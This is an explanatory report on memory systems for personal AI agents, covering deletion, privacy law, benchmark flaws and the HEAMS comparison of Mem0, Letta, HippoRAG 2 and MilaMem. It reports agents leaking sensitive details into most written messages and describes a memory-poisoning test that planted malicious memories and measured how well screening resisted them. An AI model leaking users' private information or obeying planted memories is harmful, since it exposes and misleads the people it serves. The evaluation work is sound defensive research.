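Embeddings are easy to overlook because people can't read them directly, but programs can reconstruct text from them (see the previous section). *REMORA* (2026), which presents a voice assistant that helps people remember things, argues that deleting text but leaving its embedding in the index is not real deletion. For privacy rather than speed, its designers put everything in a single database, so that one operation can remove both the text and its embedding. In their survey, 92% of participants were concerned about a system keeping their conversations, but 64% would accept an assistant that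 listened with their consent.

A designer can make deletion easier by linking every summary, fact and embedding to the messages it came from. When a user deletes a message, the program follows the links and deletes or rebuilds each record derived from it. Rebuilding requires the remaining source messages, so if those weren't kept, the program may have to delete an entire profile to remove one sentence.

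If a server fails and the company restores last week's backup, a diagnosis the user has deleted since then will return. To prevent this, the program can keep a list of the deleted records' numbers, but not their contents, and delete those records again after any restoration.

### How to check a deletion

Ruth can check most of this herself. The steps below use ChatGPT as an example because its temporary chats can read existing memories without creating new ones. In an ordinary chat, if she named her diagnosis in a question, ChatGPT could save it to memory again.

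1. **Find out what is there.** Before deleting anything, she reads the memory page. In a temporary chat with personalisation on, she asks, "Do you remember my diagnosis? If yes, tell me exactly." She also requests something that would use it, such as a letter to a new doctor.
2. **Delete every source.** She removes the saved memory, the chat, any uploaded copy of the letter and any other chat that mentions the clinic or her tablets.
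3. **Wait.** She repeats the questions after two days and again after 30.
4. **Ask several times.** An agent that still has a fact may not reveal it every time. If it does so in 27% of answers, three clean answers in a row would occur 39% of the time by luck, and ten only about 4%.
5. **Rule out guesses.** She asks the same questions on an account that has never received the information. If that account also suggests the right illness, the answer proves nothing.
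6. **Check for collateral damage.** She asks for a dinner suggestion to see whether the agent still takes her peanut allergy into account.
7. **Request a copy of her data.** She searches it for the diagnosis and for related words, such as the name of a drug.

Even if the agent no longer reveals the diagnosis when asked, copies may remain in storage. A developer can test deletion more thoroughly by storing a unique code in a test account, deleting it, and searching the databases, indexes and logs directly. The developer should also restore a backup on a separate machine and check that the code does not return.

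### Rights of access and erasure

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets Ruth get a copy of her personal data, have errors corrected and, in many circumstances, have the data erased. A company normally has one month to respond and can take two more for complex requests. Personal data include conclusions about an identifiable person, so her right to a copy covers inferred records such as "prefers trains". Her separate right to move data to another service covers only what she provided herself. A company can refuse to erase data in some cases, for example when it needs the data for a legal claim.

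The UK has kept nearly the same rights in its own version of the regulation. A 2025 act made explicit that a company answering an access request only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK regulator that erasing data from a trained model "may not be possible without retraining the model". This is another reason to keep personal facts in a store separate from the model.

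California's Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to businesses above certain thresholds, gives residents the right to know what a business holds about them, to correct it and to have it deleted. Businesses generally have 45 days to respond, or 90 with an extension. The right to know covers inferences, but the right to delete covers information that the business collected from the consumer, so Ruth's claim to have an inference deleted is less certain than her claim to have her own words deleted. The state also runs a platform, DROP, that sends one deletion request to all registered data brokers, but it wouldn't help with an assistant she uses directly.

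Jarin and colleagues want regulators to apply these rights explicitly to long-term memory. Companies would have to disclose everything about a user that can influence the agent and ensure that deleted information no longer affects its answers or tool use. Regulators could check the second requirement from outside, with tests like those in *FORGETMENOT*.

If Ruth's agent keeps its store only on her laptop, she has no company to send a request to. She can delete the files herself, but she must also find the backups.

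### When a court or a sale decides

A court can stop a company from deleting data. In May 2025, in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a US judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order applied to most personal accounts, although those users had no part in the dispute. OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended that September, but it had to keep what it had already set aside. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

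Removing names only partly protects Ruth, because a letter about her illness, insurer and town could still identify her. The store could not have preserved her diagnosis if it had never contained it.

A company that fails may try to sell its customers' data, which may be among its most valuable assets. The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. That June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop it from selling genetic data without customers' consent. The same dispute could arise over an assistant's stored chats, and users may not expect that a court could decide who can buy them.

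US bankruptcy law gives personal data some protection. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids passing personal data to outsiders, the company can sell the data only in a way that fits the policy, or with court approval after a privacy ombudsman has had the chance to report. The protection therefore depends partly on the policy's wording, which few users have read.

23andMe's buyer was TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki. It promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. Ruth could not count on such a promise if her agent's provider failed. To keep her chats from a buyer, she would need to delete them before the sale closed, and the provider would have to remove them from its logs and backups by then.

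## Testing accuracy, cost and privacy together

Most of the candidate memory systems for Ruth's agent have published scores, usually from the same few tests. But scores from different studies often conflict, and most of these tests measure only whether the agent remembers. An agent that never forgot Ruth's diagnosis could score well even if it mentioned the diagnosis in every letter it wrote.

### What the common tests ask

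| Test | History | Questions | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 10 conversations between two people, about 16,600 tokens each | 1,986 in five categories | Words shared with a reference answer or, in most recent studies, a judging model's approval |
| LongMemEval | Chats with an assistant, about 115,000 tokens per question (1.5 million in a larger version) | 500 covering five abilities | A judging model's approval |
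| BEAM | 100 conversations with an assistant, from 100,000 to 10 million tokens | 2,000 covering ten abilities | Each required point in the answer earns 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| PrefEval | A preference, then up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation | 1,000 pairs of preference and request, each in three forms | A written answer, or a choice among four, that fits the preference |

LoCoMo's questions cover single facts, facts from several sessions, dates, and conclusions the conversation only implies. A fifth category covers things that never came up. *MemRouter* (2026) describes the official scoring, which reduces words to their stems and computes an F1 score from the words the answer shares with the reference. If the reference is "Ruth is allergic to peanuts", the correct answer "Peanuts" scores 0.33 and the dangerously wrong answer "Ruth is allergic to almonds" scores 0.80. This is a good reason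 to have a model judge the answers instead.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests memory with conversations in which users reveal facts in passing. For example, a user asks for help with car insurance and mentions a new car. The questions cover single facts, facts from several sessions, changed facts, dates, and 30 cases where the right response is to say that the information is missing. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that every answer is something somebody said outright, so the test does not show whether a memory captures how a person reasons.

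BEAM, introduced in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025), covers much longer histories. Language models planned each storyline, wrote the conversation and proposed questions, which people then checked. An answer to a question about dinner with Nora might have to include that Ruth can't eat peanuts, that she can eat almonds and that Nora is vegetarian. At Ruth's rate of use, a BEAM conversation of one million tokens would take eleven months, and one of ten million would take nine years.

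PrefEval is the closest of the four to a personal agent's main job. According to *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), the preferences in PrefEval concern everyday subjects such as travel, shopping and entertainment.

### Errors in the answer key and the judge

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports 99 errors in the reference answers to 1,540 LoCoMo questions, or 6.4%, so a perfect system would score about 93.6%. One reference answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. The car's model name appears only in a search term that memory systems don't receive. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

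Penfield Labs also wrote a deliberately wrong answer to each question and gave these answers to GPT-4o-mini, the usual judge, with the usual instructions. The judge accepted 62.8% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two thirds of vague answers that were on the right subject but gave none of the details. A memory system that loses details during extraction will tend to produce this kind of answer. For example, if the question were what Ruth is allergic to, the judge might well accept "She has mentioned some dietary restrictions."

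The 1,540 questions exclude LoCoMo's fifth category, which has 446 questions and serious scoring problems. *ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026) found that 444 of them have no reference answer, and that a widely used scoring script marks every reply to those wrong, even a correct refusal. Tanguturi's company promotes a rival test, but it is easy to check that the answers are missing. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes a different rule, which gives a point whenever the model says it has no information. Under that rule, a system that had deleted everything would get full marks in this category. A LoCoMo score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes these questions.

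LongMemEval has a different weakness, which is that its standard histories are short enough to fit into the context windows of most current models. A high score on 115,000 tokens is weak evidence of how a system will handle the million or more that Ruth produces in a year. Penfield Labs goes further and calls the benchmark a test of the context window rather than of memory. That goes too far, because a model can receive a whole history and still answer badly. In the original study, GPT-4o answered 60.6% of questions correctly from the full history and 87.0% when it received only the relevant sessions.

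Companies also dispute each other's results. Zep pointed out that full context had beaten Mem0 in Mem0's own LoCoMo test. It argued that such a test was too easy to be useful and noted that LoCoMo has no questions about changed facts. Mem0's co-founder challenged Zep's own claim of 84%, disputing which questions Zep had counted. Many of the differences between systems may not be real. Penfield's *Proposal* reports that 56% of comparisons between systems within single LoCoMo categories are statistically indistinguishable from noise.

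### HEAMS: six systems and ten tests

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tests the same memory systems for accuracy, cost, privacy, user control and resistance to attack. The project comes from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, with funding from Mozilla. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, was the agent throughout, and GPT-4o-mini judged most of the answers.

Two of the six set-ups are baselines. One has no memory, and the other gives the model the most recent messages that fit within a fixed token budget, which is a limited form of full context. Three others are Mem0 and HippoRAG 2, both described earlier, and Letta, the successor to MemGPT. The sixth, MilaMem, is the team's prototype. It keeps each message as written, searches by words and embeddings, and returns the newer version when a search matches an outdated record.

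Five of the ten tests measure accuracy. STALE tests whether the agent recognises that an old fact no longer applies, and Evo-Memory tests whether remembering earlier tasks helps it solve new ones.

| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM 100,000 | BEAM 500,000 | BEAM 1 million | STALE | Evo-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.7% | 6.8% | 13.8% | 13.9% | 15.6% | 10.6% | 80.4% |
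| Full context, limited | 93.8% | 51.0% | 50.8% | 31.4% | 29.9% | 69.8% | 81.8% |
| Mem0 | 81.2% | 71.0% | 50.5% | 47.0% | 44.9% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| Letta | 74.2% | 54.6% | 51.5% | 43.9% | 45.9% | 36.4% | 81.4% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 89.4% | 71.2% | 61.3% | 58.7% | 59.7% | 56.5% | 80.7% |
| MilaMem | 81.6% | 73.2% | 59.8% | 52.6% | 57.3% | 56.2% | 80.9% |

A designer who looked only at LoCoMo would choose full context, but full context came last among the systems with memory once histories reached half a million tokens. At one million tokens, only about the latest eighth of the conversation fit within the budget.

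The 93.8% on LoCoMo is slightly above the 93.6% that a perfect system should score against the faulty answer key. Lenient judging helps explain this. The judge accepted an answer with one correct item from a list, a date up to 14 days off or a duration up to 50% off. It could also consult the original conversation, but only to accept an answer the key would reject. Under these rules, 30 April would count as correct for Ruth's dinner on 18 April.

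The no-memory baseline shows which questions need memory. On Evo-Memory, no system beat it by more than 1.4 points. On BEAM's preference questions with a million tokens of history, the agent without memory passed 57 of 70, and MilaMem passed 67. An answer passes if it earns at least half the available points, which a sensible general recommendation can apparently do without any knowledge of the user. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent remembers preferences.

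### Tokens and running time

| System | LongMemEval: tokens per question | LongMemEval: seconds per question | BEAM 1 million: tokens per question | BEAM 1 million: seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 344 | 2 | 399 | 5 |
| Full context, limited | 127,328 | 3 | 122,020 | 8 |
| Mem0 | 1,815 | 813 | 1,390 | 235 |
| Letta | 3,098 | 106 | 5,050 | 41 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 6,537 | 1,533 | 12,056 | 408 |
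| MilaMem | 4,155 | 571 | 7,629 | 351 |

The time per question includes a share of the time spent building the memory, which is divided by the number of questions about each history, so it doesn't measure how long a user waits for an answer. LongMemEval has one question per history, so that question's time includes all the building time. BEAM divides the building time among 20 questions and LoCoMo among about 154, which is why Mem0 took only 3.2 seconds per question on LoCoMo.

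HippoRAG 2 took about two and a quarter hours to process each million-token conversation, including the time to generate answers. Ruth would take eleven months to produce that much text, so the processing would average about 25 seconds a day. A designer could run it overnight, but importing several years of old chats would take most of a day.

The token figures count only the answering agent's tokens, not those the memory systems used to write and search their stores, so they can't show which system costs less in total.

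### Helpful messages that leak

For the privacy test, the agent wrote 729 emails and chat messages for particular recipients. The memory held details that belonged in each message and others that did not. Models judged whether each message was helpful, how many of the details that belonged it included and whether it revealed any that did not.

| System | Messages with a leak | Permitted details included | Helpful | Helpful with no leak |
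|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2.9% | 26.5% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Full context, limited | 69.0% | 96.5% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 68.9% | 84.6% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 62.3% | 78.3% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.7% | 96.1% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 57.6% | 63.1% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with a recall rule | 31.8% | 57.5% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

HippoRAG 2 was helpful on 94.8% of tasks and leaked on 71.7%. On the measure in the last column, every ordinary memory system did worse than no memory. These rates are for single messages, so they can't be compared with the violation rates in CIMemories.

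The recall rule adds a second model between the memory and the agent to check each retrieved record. This model passes on sensitive information only if the task clearly needs it and the recipient should have it. When in doubt, it withholds the record. The rule cut the share of messages that leaked sensitive information from 57.6% to 31.8%, but it also cut the share of helpful messages by 4.8 percentage points. Leaks fell from 61.5% to 28.0% in healthcare tasks, but only from 69.6% to 53.6% in messages to friends, perhaps because it is harder to say what a friend should not know.

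The rule passes or withholds whole records. If one of Ruth's messages mentioned both her allergy and her diagnosis, the rule would reveal both or neither. Storing one fact per record would help, although it can reduce accuracy elsewhere. Goel and colleagues tried the rule only with MilaMem, so its effect on HippoRAG 2 is unknown.

### Control over what is stored

In the deletion and editing tests, each agent answers every question twice, before and after the user requests a change. An agent gets credit only if its first answer was correct. Without this condition, the agent with no memory would have passed 94 of the 100 deletion tests.

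| System | Describes its contents | Erases on request | Edits on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, limited | 84.0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Mem0 | 80.7% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Letta | 65.9% | 19.0% | 3.7% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 81.6% | 0% | 3.7% |
| MilaMem | 82.6% | 47.0% | 3.1% |

MilaMem has the best erasure result, at 47%, but this measures only whether the agent stopped revealing the fact. The record itself stays in a raw log. BEMULA and FORGETMENOT also found that deletion often fails.

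The editing scores are worse than they would be for a simple correction, because the test covers facts that depend on the changed one. If Ruth moved to a different clinic, for example, the agent would also have to change its answer about which bus she takes there, without mentioning the old one. Few current systems work out these further changes.

The scores for describing what is stored should also be compared with a baseline. An agent with no memory scored 35.2%, mainly by correctly reporting that it found nothing and by revealing nothing irrelevant.

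A separate test added a rule about what MilaMem may store. Each of twelve policies banned one category, such as health, and the researchers tried to store the same 96 facts under each. With the rule, the system later recalled at most 15.6% of the banned facts and 84.5% of the permitted ones. But the rule also rejected health facts half the time when the policy banned a different category. If Ruth told her agent not to store legal matters, it might also fail to store her peanut allergy. A rule that limits recall is safer for her than one that limits storage, because a record that the agent wrongly withholds remains stored.

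### Planted memories

The security test placed 360 malicious or misleading memories in MilaMem and checked whether they influenced the agent's answers. With no protection, the agent resisted 40.0% of them. It resisted 85.0% when a model screened memories before storage, 82.2% when it screened them at retrieval, and 88.6% with both. With both checks, resistance rose from 25.0% to 96.7% for the type of attack that had worked best without protection, but only from 30.0% to 68.3% for another type.

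These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers wrote the screening rules using examples from the test. The test also contained no harmless memories, so it didn't measure how many the rules would block by mistake. And the researchers put the planted text directly into the memory store instead of testing whether an attacker could get it there through an email or web page.

### The limits of HEAMS

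Each result comes from a single run of one configuration, and Goel and colleagues didn't check the judging models against human judgments. The judge is GPT-4o-mini, the same model that accepted many wrong answers in the LoCoMo audit, although with different instructions. The team also developed MilaMem on some of the same families of tests it later used in the comparison.

HEAMS compares systems with different commands by connecting each one through an adapter, a small program that translates a common set of commands. Some functions aren't available through the adapters. Mem0 can delete a record by its number, but its adapter doesn't offer this, so the 0% for erasure reflects the adapter and is little evidence about Mem0's own product. All the tests use chat with a single user, so they don't cover an agent that sends email or shares a memory between several people.

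### Why the same system scores 49% and 71%

In the March 2026 cost study, Mem0 scored 49.0% on LongMemEval and full context scored 82.4%. The ranking was the opposite in HEAMS, where Mem0 scored 71.0% and full context scored 51.0%.

| | Cost study, March 2026 | HEAMS, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Reasoning | On | Off |
| Full context | The whole history, about 102,000 tokens | The latest messages within a budget, about 127,000 tokens in all |
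| Records retrieved from Mem0 | 20 | 10 |
| Judge | GPT-5-mini, majority of three votes | GPT-4o-mini |

A more lenient judge could have raised Mem0's score in HEAMS, but it would have raised the full-context score too, so there must be at least two causes.

For full context, the token budget accounts for part of the drop. In 5.6% of the questions, the text that the model received contained none of the evidence, and in others it probably lacked part of it. But the agent also seems to have missed many facts that it did receive. It correctly answered only 65.7% of the questions that depend on one user message or session, compared with 98.6% when HippoRAG 2 selected the text. Turning off reasoning is a likely cause, since the model couldn't work through a long text before answering. The choice of model is a less likely cause, because He, Zhoubian and colleagues measured 84% for full context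 with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

For Mem0, the difference probably comes from what it stored. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit had a small model extract facts from the user's messages only. In LongMemEval, 56 of the 500 questions are about something the assistant said, so leaving out the assistant's messages could have lowered the score by up to 11 points, half of the gap. The records also seem to have differed in length. The 20 that Mem0 returned in the March study came to about 1,050 tokens, whereas in HEAMS ten records added roughly 1,500 tokens to the prompt and answer. Longer records may have kept more of the dates and circumstances that the questions are about, though some of the extra length could be labels.

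Neither study changed these settings one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown. Both rankings can be correct for their own settings. The HEAMS result is more relevant to a designer who plans to turn off reasoning to save time.

The conflicting LoCoMo scores have similar causes. Full context scored 72.9% in the test by Mem0's developers and 74% in Peng's, both with GPT-4o-mini, but 92% to 95% in the studies that used newer models. Mem0 scored 57.7% in the March study, 66.9% in its developers' test and 81.2% in HEAMS. The March study lists all 1,986 questions, including the faulty fifth category, while the other two left that category out. Comparing such scores across papers is therefore a poor way to judge which memory is better.

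### A test that a designer can run

The following procedure avoids most of these problems.

1. Use the same answering model, reasoning setting, instructions and judge for every memory system. Then repeat the test with a second answering model, because Spencer cites evidence that rankings can change with the model.
2. Include an agent with no memory and one with full context. Report how much of the history the second one actually receives.
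3. Test histories as long as the user's will become, and at several lengths on the way. Write the facts before the conversations, as Spencer did, so that the answer key doesn't depend on a model's reading of the text.
4. Measure the tokens and time for writing separately from those for answering, then divide the writing cost by the number of questions the user is likely to ask.
5. Score leaks and helpfulness on the same messages, and report the share that are both helpful and free of leaks.
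6. For deletion, ask before and after the request, and check that unrelated facts are still there.
7. Count refusals separately from wrong answers. When Spencer's most accurate system was wrong, it gave a specific false answer 93.9% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know.
8. Give the judge some deliberately wrong answers, including vague ones, and have people mark a sample of the real ones.
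9. Run everything at least three times and report the uncertainty.

For a share p of n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 71% on 500 questions has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 500), or about 4 percentage points. The HEAMS scores of 71.0%, 71.2% and 73.2% on LongMemEval are therefore too close to rank Mem0, HippoRAG 2 and MilaMem, while Letta's 54.6% is clearly lower. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. MilaMem's 47% for erasure is based on 100 requests, so its margin is about 10 points.

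The formula assumes that the questions are independent. LoCoMo's questions come from only ten conversations, so its real margins of error are wider than the formula gives. The formula also leaves out errors by the judge and differences between runs.

When two systems answer the same questions, it is better to compare them question by question. If one system alone is right on 60 of the 500 questions and the other alone on 50, the first leads by 10 questions, or 2 points. The margin of error on that lead is about 1.96 × √110 / 500, or 4.1 points, so the test has not shown which system is better.

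### Choosing a system for Ruth

Ruth's history will reach a million tokens in eleven months, so BEAM at that length is the most relevant accuracy test in HEAMS. HippoRAG 2 scored 59.7% and MilaMem 57.3% on 700 questions, a difference within the margin of error. Mem0 and Letta were more than ten points behind, and limited full context scored half as high as HippoRAG 2. HippoRAG 2 and MilaMem each need less than half a minute of processing a day at Ruth's rate. The designer can reasonably take these two to the next stage and keep full context as a baseline.

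In healthcare tasks, HippoRAG 2 leaked private information in 81.1% of messages, compared with 61.5% for MilaMem and 28.0% for MilaMem with the recall rule. Nobody has published results for HippoRAG 2 with the rule, so the designer should add the rule to both systems and test them on tasks like Ruth's.

One set of tasks could be writing 200 letters to doctors, landlords, employers and friends, each with a list of what it should and should not contain. Another could be 100 requests about food that never mention allergies, such as ordering satay for six. A third could be 100 requests to forget something, each with questions before and after. The designer should set the pass marks before seeing any results. For the food requests, the only sensible limit is zero failures, although a system that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 100.

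No system in HEAMS did well enough for Ruth to rely on it alone. Out of 100 messages, MilaMem with the recall rule would produce about 70 helpful ones, 24 of which would contain a leak. Ruth should see each letter before the agent sends it. The designer should keep her allergy in a short profile that the recall rule can't block, and give her a page where she can delete records directly, including from the raw log.

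With those protections in place, the published figures favor starting with MilaMem and the recall rule, although MilaMem is a research prototype. If HippoRAG 2 leaked no more than MilaMem under the same rule and still wrote more helpful letters, the designer should switch to it.
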